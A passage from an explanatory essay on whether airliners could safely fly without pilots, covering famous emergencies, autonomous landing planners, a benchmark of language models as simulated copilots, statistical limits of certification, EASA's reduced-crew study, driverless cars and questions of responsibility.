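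The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. A rule for this decision would have to compare the risk of returning with the risk of landing on the river. If an immediate turn to runway 13 succeeds 5 times in 7, as it did in the simulator, and a failed return kills everyone on board while a successful one kills nobody, then returning would kill an average of two-sevenths of the people on board, or about 29 per cent. The river is the better choice unless landing on it would kill more than that. The path back to LaGuardia also crossed Manhattan, so a failed return could have killed people on the ground.

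Nobody had a reliable estimate of how many people a landing on the river would kill. The outcome was partly luck, because the aircraft carried rafts that the rules did not require for that flight, and rescuers were close by. Airbus said in a filing quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) that a return to the airport was "technically feasible" but landing on the river seemed the most appropriate decision. The NTSB agreed that the river gave the best chance of survival.

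### United 232 and Qantas 32

The crew of United Airlines flight 232 had no procedure for their emergency. On 19 July 1989 a fan disk burst in the tail engine of their DC-10, and FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* explains that the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The normal steering controls no longer worked, so the crew improvised by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other, which gave them limited control over direction. An off-duty training pilot on board helped them, according to AirlineGeeks' *30 Years Later* (2019).

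They reached Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed while landing. NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* counts 111 deaths among the 296 people on board. Test pilots who later tried to repeat the landing in simulators could not make a survivable one.

This is the strongest of the three cases for keeping people in the cockpit, because the crew worked out a new way to fly while the aircraft was barely controllable. But engineers later automated much the same technique. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, using a program that controlled its path through engine thrust alone.

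Procedures existed for the separate failures on Qantas flight 32, but nobody had planned for so many at once. On 4 November 2010 an engine burst as the Airbus A380 climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Fragments tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. World of Aviation lists warnings about engines, hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls, and mentions reports of more than 50 in all.

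ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that the crew completed the required actions and landed safely back at Singapore. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the Australian investigators also found that the crew had followed standard procedures, so they improvised only modestly. For instance, when the landing-distance program gave no answer, the crew removed its assumption of a wet runway, because the runway was dry, and the program then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare.

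Both crews had more help than usual, so neither flight is good evidence of what two pilots would manage, let alone one. *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) reports that five pilots were in the Qantas cockpit because one captain was training to check other pilots and another was supervising the training.

### Why a rule can fail without warning

A rule that engineers fit to past cases can be very accurate on similar cases and badly wrong just beyond them. The lift from a wing is a good example. At small angles between the wing and the air, lift rises in almost a straight line. Suppose a rule based on thousands of measurements between 0 and 10 degrees predicts lift, in standard units, as

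0.3 + 0.1 × angle

At 10 degrees the rule predicts a lift of 1.3, which is right. At 20 degrees it predicts 2.3, but the real lift is only about 1 because this wing stalls at 15 degrees. The measurements below 10 degrees show no sign of the stall, and more tests in that range would only confirm that the rule is accurate there.

The rule also gives no sign of trouble, because it calculates an answer for 20 degrees the same way it does for 5. Recht's argument for statistical rules does not apply here, because a new kind of emergency has no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

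Engineers can add an alarm for any input outside the recorded range. That would catch an angle of 20 degrees, but it might miss a new combination of ordinary values. Flight 1549's height was normal for a climb, and slow engines are normal in a descent. With 20 factors at five levels each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, while the world's jets made only 244 million flights in the decade that Holbrook studied. An alarm is also of limited use unless a pilot or a back-up program can take over.

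A rule based on physics is less vulnerable than one learned from examples. If engineers include the stall in their equations, the program doesn't need examples of one to avoid it. The equations can still be wrong for a damaged aircraft, or the program can receive false data from the sensors.

Pilots can also do badly when events differ from what they have practised, as those in Casner's simulator did. So the difficulty of unfamiliar cases is not enough reason to prefer pilots without testing whether they cope better than machines.

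### The case for automation in a new emergency

Famous rescues are a selected sample of emergencies. Crews have also lost aircraft in unfamiliar ones, including Air France 447 and the two 737 MAX crashes. The NTSB also discusses Swissair flight 111, which crashed in 1998 after a fire on board. The checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

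Even the crew of flight 1549 made mistakes that a machine would probably have avoided. The captain thought he was holding the best gliding speed, but the aircraft was slower than that for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that normally leaves a safe margin above a stall. This contributed to a hard impact that damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributes the low speed partly to stress and a heavy workload. Repeated warnings about the ground probably also blocked the low-speed warning.

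Software can also plan a glide much faster than a crew can. Paul and colleagues developed a program that tries paths made of a turn, a straight line and another turn, and checks whether each would bring the aircraft to the runway at the right height. If the aircraft is too high, the program adds a spiral or a longer final approach. It then compares the actual descent with the predicted one and corrects its estimate of how well the aircraft glides, so it can allow for undiagnosed damage.

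In a simulation of flight 1549, the program could find landing paths up to 28 seconds after the bird strike, or 36 seconds with a better assumed glide performance. The captain rejected runway 13 at 54 seconds, so his judgement is consistent with the simulation. A machine that acted within ten seconds might have had a landing path that the crew no longer had, but it would still have had to determine whether returning was safer than landing in the river.

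Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, tested a more advanced planner on a simulated Cessna 182 light aircraft whose engine had failed near Washington. The planner searches for a path that avoids busy airspace and can also account for how many people live below. In 1,000 cases, planning around air traffic alone took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop. The search failed in 18 cases, but a simpler geometric method found a path in each. In 716 cases the two methods' paths differed noticeably in their risk from other traffic, and the search found the less risky path in 621 of them. A more thorough search could find the best path, but it took minutes, so Tekaslan and Atkins chose the faster one.

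The researchers assumed that the aircraft could reach at least one landing site and that the wind was steady and known. Every site in their test was an airport. Flight 1549 soon had no airport within reach, and a planner like this one would have evaluated the Hudson only if somebody had added it to the list of landing sites.

Other researchers are working on the flying itself. *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026) describes a method meant to keep an unpowered Cessna at a safe speed, which the captain of flight 1549 had trouble maintaining. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) deals with the last 40 metres of an airliner's unpowered descent. Its method separates hard limits, which the aircraft must never break, from soft ones, which it may break if necessary. Above about 22 metres, the simulated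 aircraft could land safely only by breaking a soft limit. A program can therefore break a rule in an emergency, as a crew might, but people must decide in advance which rules it may break.

Some researchers train controllers by trial and error on simulated failures, much as Garrison proposed. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes a controller that learned to recover a jet trainer from dangerous attitudes. Experts judged it better than classical methods, but the experts worked for Turkish Aerospace, the company behind the project.

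*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulated test that is closer to what the fourth premise needs, because it includes a fault missing from the training. The researchers trained the controller with control surfaces stuck in one position, then tested it with a surface that jumped between positions for up to ten seconds. But they had thought of the new fault themselves, and it affected the same parts of the aircraft.

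### Language models in a simulated cockpit

Large language models might seem better suited to unfamiliar emergencies, because they have learned from much more than flight records and can reason about a fault in words. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 73 simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The emergencies included engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that would not come down.

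Each model acted as the second pilot, reading instruments and setting switches on the assumption that someone else was flying. It had no emergency checklist, so it had to rely on its own knowledge and on how the aircraft responded. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every required result without breaking a safety rule. Each model tried each task three times.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs, and the worst in 12.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the safety rules in 97.3 per cent of runs, so most of its failures came from leaving something undone. Across all the models, two-thirds of failed runs achieved the critical results but missed at least one other requirement.

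The models were also inconsistent, which weakens one of the main arguments for replacing people. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missed in failed runs were ones the model had carried out in another run of the same task. Goldberg found the same kind of inconsistency in psychologists.

Models made other mistakes by applying general knowledge where the aircraft's handbook required something else. One model left a standby battery off while restoring electrical power, because switching it off had been part of the procedure for an electrical fire. On 20 tasks from the scenarios where several models made the same kind of mistake, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent on 20 comparison tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. These mistakes are worrying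 because a model would have to rely on general knowledge when no procedure exists.

Yuan and colleagues did not give the tasks to pilots, so the scores don't show whether the models are better or worse than people. Every task also has an answer in the aircraft's handbook. The crew of flight 1549 had to recognise that much of their checklist did not fit their situation, and this test does not measure that ability.

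### How far recent AI answers the objection

Recent research weakens the objection for foreseen failures and many combinations of them. If engineers understand the physics and the aircraft can measure what still works, software can plan a landing before a crew have finished discussing one. For events that no procedure covers, the objection used to be that a machine could only follow steps somebody had written. The doubt now is whether a machine would detect that its model of the situation is wrong, or find a landing place that isn't on its list.

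Such events can decide whether removing pilots makes flying safer, even if they are very rare. In the earlier example, crews rescued 5 flights per million and a machine had to match 97 per cent of those rescues. Suppose 4 of the 5 involve foreseen failures, 0.8 involve unplanned combinations and 0.2 involve events that no procedure covers. If the machine handles 99 per cent of the foreseen failures, 95 per cent of the combinations and half of the rest, it makes 4.82 rescues, or 96.4 per cent, which is just below the threshold. If it instead handles 80 per cent of the events that no procedure covers, it reaches 97.6 per cent and meets the threshold.

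Nobody knows the real figures, but researchers could start to measure them. One team could devise emergencies, keep them secret from the developers, and give them to crews and machines in the same simulator. Somebody would still have thought of these emergencies, but neither the crews nor the developers could have prepared for them.

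## How an aircraft without pilots could be shown to be safe

Simulated emergencies could show whether a machine handles them better than a crew does, but a regulator also needs to know how often the machine would crash in service. The fifth premise is that its makers can show this before lives depend on the machine. The most direct way is to fly it many times and count the crashes.

A record without crashes still leaves some doubt, and statisticians have a quick way to measure it, called the rule of three. After n trials with no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If each flight crashes with probability p, the chance of n flights in a row without a crash is

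(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

When np is 3, this is about 5 per cent, so a machine with a crash rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record.

Suppose again that airliners with pilots have one fatal accident in every five million flights. To show that a machine is at least as safe, its makers would need 15 million flights without a fatal crash. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would take 30 years to fly that many. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 24 million flights, though it would not prove the machine worse than pilots.

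Even a machine that is safer than pilots could easily fail this test:

| Machine's true rate of fatal accidents | Chance of 15 million flights without one |
|---|---|
| One in 5 million (the same as pilots) | 5% |
| One in 10 million | 22% |
| One in 25 million | 55% |
| One in 50 million | 74% |

The rule also assumes that crashes occur independently, which is false when a fleet shares a fault. In the earlier example of a shared fault that destroys 150 aircraft at once, the machine had a two in three chance of going twenty years, or 600 million flights, without a crash. If it did, the rule of three would put its accident rate below one in 200 million flights, when the true average was one in 10 million.

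Software updates also make safety harder to show, because a clean record applies only to the software version that flew those flights. A new version can introduce a new fault, and Airbus concluded that this happened on the A320. If the makers change the program every year, they may never collect 15 million flights with the same version.

### One failure in a billion hours

American and European certification rules already set a much stricter target for individual failures. Any failure that would stop an airliner from flying and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance takes to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

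The limit for each possible catastrophic failure, one in a billion flight hours, comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them.

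Engineers can meet this target for hardware without testing anything for a billion hours. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and an identical part can do its job, both will fail independently in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough to support the 100,000-hour figure for each part.

This method doesn't work for software, because a back-up copy contains the same mistakes. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate for software by experiment. Testing it directly would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night. Engineers can also fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but they would have to extrapolate far beyond anything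 they had observed.

Having separate teams write different programs doesn't solve the problem either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing that two programs fail independently enough would take as much testing as showing that one program is reliable enough.

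They claimed only that testing can't prove software is that reliable, not that software can't be. Regulators have accepted this for decades, and they require a strict development process instead of a measured failure rate. Engineers must trace each part of the program to a written requirement, test every branch and have other people check the work. Airliners whose controls depend on computers have flown on that basis since the 1980s.

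The makers of an aircraft without pilots could reasonably ask for the same treatment. But a development process mainly ensures that a program meets its requirements, and most serious accidents and incidents involving software come from mistakes in the requirements. On the Qantas flight that dived over the Indian Ocean, the computers followed a design that didn't allow for two bursts of false data 1.2 seconds apart. Without pilots, the requirements would also have to cover what crews now work out for themselves, such as what to do when a checklist doesn't fit the emergency.

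### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers can simulate 15 million flights quickly, and they can save more time by simulating only the dangerous ones. Suppose one flight in 100,000 meets a dangerous situation and all fatal accidents begin in such situations. To match a rate of one fatal accident in five million flights, the machine can fail in at most one of every 50 dangerous situations. By the rule of three, 150 simulated situations without a failure would be enough to show this.

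That figure is reliable only if the engineers know how often dangerous situations occur and the simulator includes all the kinds that matter. Simulation can't verify either condition. If the simulator leaves out an event that would make the machine crash once in two million flights, the machine could pass every simulated test and still be more than twice as dangerous as pilots.

Near misses provide evidence from real flights and are far more common than crashes. If crews have 300 serious incidents for each fatal accident, they have one incident in about 17,000 flights, and 50,000 flights without a serious incident could show that a machine does as well. But the ratio for pilots may not apply to machines. A machine might seldom come close to an accident but be unable to recover when it does. If it had only 30 incidents for each fatal accident, the same rate of incidents would mean ten times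 as many fatal accidents.

Some supporters, including Garrison, expect cargo airlines to fly without pilots first, because a crash would kill nobody on board. A fleet of 500 freighters making two flights a day would complete 365,000 flights in a year. That would be enough to expose a very unsafe machine, since a year without a crash would rule out an accident rate above about one in 120,000. But the fleet would need 41 years to reach 15 million flights, and people on the ground would bear some of the risk without having chosen to.

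Removing pilots in stages looks more promising. An airline would first run the machine in the background while two pilots fly, and compare its decisions with theirs. The world's jets make roughly 24 million flights a year, so if most of them carried the machine, the comparison could cover 15 million flights in less than a year. Like bail records, though, it would not show what would have happened under the machine's decisions. Next, the machine would fly while the pilots supervised. Each time they took over, investigators could use a simulator to test whether the machine would have crashed. These tests could also provide an actual count of how often pilots rescue flights.

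None of these methods proves a rate of one in a billion, but a regulator could combine them. If a machine did well in simulations, had few incidents and seldom needed its pilots, it would be reasonable to let it do more. Removing the pilots would still be the difficult step, because supervised flights can't show how the machine performs when nobody is there to correct it.

### Europe's study of smaller crews

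The most thorough attempt to test flying with fewer pilots is a study for EASA, published in June 2025. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres and the consultancy Deep Blue assessed proposals for extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot rests during cruise, and for single-pilot operations.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the method used for the first proposal. The team listed the situations a crew may face in cruise, from a radio call to a fire, and asked how each would change with only one pilot at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

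European airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend the time one pilot flies alone to up to two and a half hours.

#### Incapacitation

A pilot can easily see that a colleague has collapsed, but confusion or drowsiness is harder to notice. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, and averaged a minute and a half. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a colleague at this. Cameras and eye trackers may miss some signs, especially in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots would probably reject sensors worn on the body. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next check, and cargo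 flights may have no cabin crew.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the companion report on single-pilot flights, cites American records of pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time.

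The same report gives a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, or 45 per billion. A lone pilot would therefore fail 45 times as often as regulators allow for a catastrophic fault in a machine. The true figure may be higher, since the report on the first proposal puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. Either figure is too high for an aircraft that can't land without its pilot.

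#### Fatigue and waking up

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which five crews flew an A320 simulator while the first officer slept in the cockpit. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone. Fatigue was likely because the pilots had arrived at three in the morning after an average of less than four hours' sleep and were not allowed coffee during the flight.

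For three of the crews, the researchers closed the destination airport 67 minutes into the rest period, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so his captain had to do both jobs.

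Five crews are too few for a statistical test, and the sleepers had woken from light sleep. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. But after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

#### Decisions without a colleague

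In the other experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario a passenger's illness got worse, and in the other two hydraulic systems failed. The captain was out of the cockpit when each emergency began. After returning, the captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the call before taking part, to allow for grogginess.

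In 8 of the 18 runs, the pilot left alone chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of those the crew later changed it. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it, and realised this only while explaining his decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because a second warning sounded.

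The mistakes support the case for a second opinion, but the experiment can't show how many of them a crew of two would also have made, because no crew flew these emergencies with both pilots present from the start. All the lone pilots dealt correctly with the failed hydraulic systems, and most did not find dealing with the sick passenger very demanding. The A350's automation helped a great deal, and several pilots thought the hydraulic failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

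The planned procedures worked less well. Most captains began helping before their 15 minutes were over, and several pilots called the delay artificial. First officers also worried about waking a captain without a good reason, and five of the nine did not call until a doctor on board had asked for an immediate landing. In a real operation, first officers could feel more pressure to wait, especially if the flight could reach its destination only by using the full rest periods.

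Rutten and colleagues also note that the lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

#### The finding

The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum crew operations. EASA adopted much the same conclusion, but only for current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research.

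The study found a lack of proof, partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. It therefore mostly assessed today's cockpit with one pilot absent, and does not show whether the aircraft manufacturers want to build would be safe enough. But EASA was right not to assume that undisclosed systems would work.

Rutten and colleagues also expect airlines to pay for new equipment and training, with no clear savings unless regulators change existing rules to let crews work longer. Manufacturers and pilots' associations took part in the consultation. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that EASA decided to keep the project out of public conferences because the subject was sensitive.

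### What a new cockpit would have to do

An aircraft that one pilot can safely fly during cruise would need several things that current airliners lack or have only in part:

- a monitor that notices a confused or drowsy pilot about as quickly as a colleague would
- automatic flight that survives serious failures and keeps the aircraft safe until the other pilot is ready
- checks on the pilot's actions, especially ones that can't be undone, such as shutting down an engine
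- a program that suggests where to divert, taking account of weather and damage
- a clear summary of what has happened for the pilot who has been asleep
- protection against a pilot or an intruder who means harm.

EASA calls this a "Smart Cockpit" and wants airlines to use the technology on flights with two pilots first. The agency will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its benefit there. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change.

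This is staged removal, and it suits some of the new systems well. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. But if the rate is roughly right, a million flight hours would include about 2,000 cases in which a colleague could confirm what the monitor had detected. Deliberate attacks are much too rare to test this way.

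If the only pilot of an aircraft collapsed during take-off, the aircraft would have to notice almost at once and then fly, choose an airport and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot aircraft would in practice have to be able to fly autonomously, and that the pilot's value would lie in making decisions when something unforeseen happened. Going from two pilots to one is therefore nearly as hard technically as going to none. The remaining pilot would also spend most flights monitoring a machine, which people do badly.

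A pilot on the ground could help, but assigning one to each flight would save nothing, and one responsible for several flights might face two emergencies at once. The radio link would also have to be reliable and secure. Small aircraft fly commercially with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for them, partly because they carry fewer people.

### Certifying software that learns

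The usual development process depends on tracing each part of a program to a requirement. Engineers can't do that with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. No individual number corresponds to a rule such as "do not descend below this height".

EASA's approach, developed in guidance papers since 2021, is to regulate how the network learns. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data cover them, test the system on data it has never seen, and monitor it in service for conditions outside those defined. These steps deal with known kinds of variation but are less effective for combinations of ordinary values that nobody thought to include.

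Testing cannot show that a network behaves correctly for every input within a given range, but mathematical proof can if the network is small. Engineers working on the version of ACAS X for drones replaced a table of scores of more than two gigabytes with a set of small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some of these networks would behave correctly across a whole range of inputs. But the proof covers only properties that somebody has written down, and the method becomes very slow for large networks.

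The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves aviation mostly to its own regulators, although future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. A machine-learning system that makes decisions without human supervision would need further rules.

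In the United States, the FAA's 2024 plan for AI is also to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. The plan separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep changing, which are much harder to approve because past tests may no longer apply. American rules require at least two pilots on airliners. In 2018 Congress dropped a proposed research programme on single-pilot cargo flights after pilots' unions objected. The FAA has moved faster on drones. In August 2025 it proposed rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond the operator's sight, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds.

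### Aircraft that already fly without pilots

Farmers have used unpiloted aircraft for decades. Yamaha's small helicopters began spraying Japanese rice fields around 1990, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI said that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide by the end of 2024. Most follow a planned path a few metres above a field while an operator watches, and a crash usually destroys only the drone.

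Zipline, an American company that started delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, had made a million deliveries by 2024. Its drones can come down under a parachute if something goes wrong. Even if none of those flights had killed anyone, the rule of three would show only that the rate of fatal accidents was below about one in 330,000 flights. That limit may be low enough for a light drone carrying blood to a patient who needs it, but it is about fifteen times too high for an airliner.

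Larger cargo aircraft have made far fewer uncrewed flights. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aircraft often used for freight, with nobody on board and a pilot supervising from the ground.

China has gone furthest in carrying passengers without a pilot. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with sixteen rotors and no pilot controls. In March 2025 the regulator licensed two operators to carry paying passengers. The aircraft flies short, pre-planned routes with no crew on board, while staff monitor it from the ground.

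EHang's approval shows that a regulator can accept passenger flights without a pilot if the flights are limited enough. A short sightseeing trip avoids most of what makes flying an airliner difficult, including long stretches over water, storms along the route and the choice between distant airports. It would be useful to extend such flights gradually and publish records of every failure and every intervention from the ground.

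### Why driverless cars are easier to judge

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much better evidence of safety than any maker of pilotless aircraft, partly because human drivers crash so often. Americans have about six million police-reported crashes a year, or roughly one every 500,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 100 crashes in 50 million miles, so a much safer machine would soon have a clearly better record.

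In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars. The cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same cities. Such comparisons need care, because city streets differ from motorways and people don't report every minor crash. A study with the insurer Swiss Re avoided some of these problems by counting liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26.

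Deaths are harder to compare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. The figure again comes from the rule of three, applied here to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each covering 45,000 miles a year, could drive that far in about two years, but the invented fleet of 500 freighters would need 41 years to pass the equivalent test.

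Waymo also removed its drivers in stages. For years employees sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary, and the company then withdrew them from one area at a time. Staff can still give the software guidance in ambiguous situations, but the software does the driving. If the car can't continue, it can usually stop, which is a safe response to many situations its designers didn't foresee.

Stopping creates dangers of its own when many driverless cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had failed and blocked other vehicles. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Both problems affected many cars running the same software, and the company could correct them after they appeared on the road. An airliner can't stop in mid-air and wait for help,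 so its makers would have to find more of these faults before the first flight without pilots.

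## Responsibility and consent when no person decides

Suppose all five premises hold, and a machine's makers have shown that it would have two fatal accidents a year where crews would have four. The machine might prevent all four of the crews' accidents and still lose two aircraft that any crew would have landed. Fewer people would die, but the victims' relatives could fairly ask who was responsible and why no pilot was on board.

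### Who answers for a crash

When an aircraft has a pilot, people tend to blame the pilot for accidents, sometimes unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

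One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

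Elish sees the same pattern in American news coverage of Air France 447 and traces it partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then loses control of the aircraft, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially failed. American rules also make the captain "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight computers control.

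In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Police said that the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over if needed, had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but people are bad at the kind of monitoring Uber had assigned her.

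These cases are a reason not to leave someone nominally in charge, but they don't show that removing that person would be wrong. Elish says she is not arguing against automation. In her counterexample, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to six known massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Similarly, if nobody on board can control an aircraft, only organisations such as the maker and the airline are left to blame for a crash. They may be treated more harshly than a pilot would be. *Robophobia*, by the legal scholar Woods, cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same conduct, and awarded larger damages.

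Makers who can't share the blame with a pilot have more reason to correct faults. Suppose a fault has a 20 per cent chance of causing a crash that would cost $200 million in damages, and correcting it costs $30 million. A maker that would have to pay all the damages would avoid paying $40 million on average by correcting the fault, so the correction is worth its cost. If a court would make the airline pay half the damages because its pilot reacted badly, the maker would avoid paying only $20 million on average and would lose money by correcting the fault.

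Families can also get compensation without proving that a pilot made a mistake. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline can't contest its liability for about the first $200,000 in damages for each passenger killed in an accident. It can avoid paying the rest only by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

Punishment is more difficult, because when hundreds of people help to build a system, it is hard to show that any one of them committed a crime. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the problem of many hands. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal with prosecutors over the 737 MAX, but prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

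Keeping a pilot on board would not solve that problem, because punishing the pilot for a designer's mistake would be unjust. It would be better to make a named executive answerable for the machine's safety and give that person the power to ground the fleet. Unlike the pilot in a moral crumple zone, the executive would then control what they answered for. European airlines already have to appoint an "accountable manager" with authority over the money and staff that safety requires.

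### A claim to a human decision

Some people believe that anyone facing a serious decision is entitled to have a human make it, even if a machine would be more accurate. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Woods discusses, argue that judges should be human because only humans can be defendants, though they accept that this may make decisions less accurate and less consistent. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a milder position in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, but not to make it the deciding factor, because relying on it heavily could deny defendants an individualised sentence.

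Woods replies that human judges often give no reasons, or give reasons that hide their real ones. He also objects to letting people insist on a slower, less fair process, because everyone else helps pay for it.

Even if defendants have this claim, passengers on an aircraft that is landing automatically are in a different position. A court decides what a particular person deserves or is likely to do. The defendant can dispute the facts, ask for mercy and appeal, and the state will use force to carry out the sentence. An automatic landing system makes no judgement about any passenger and treats everyone on board the same, and passengers have no information that would help it during the landing.

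Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument has a parallel in flying, because a crash that kills the passengers usually kills the pilot too. That gives the pilot a strong reason to be careful, and passengers may find it reassuring. But a machine doesn't become careless for lack of a motive, and the Germanwings co-pilot intended to die. Once a machine's makers have shown that it is safer, sharing the passengers' risk is no longer a reason to expect the pilot to land more safely.

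A passenger who falls ill has a stronger claim to be heard than the others on board, because the decision to divert is partly about that passenger, who may know that the chest pain is an old complaint. A captain dealing with a disruptive passenger also has to judge that person's conduct, and should hear their side. Someone on board who can't fly a plane could listen to these passengers and then tell the machine where to land.

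### What laws on human oversight require

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law covers the use of personal data, so it could apply to an automated decision to refuse somebody a ticket but not to one about an aircraft's flaps or thrust. European data protection authorities say human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

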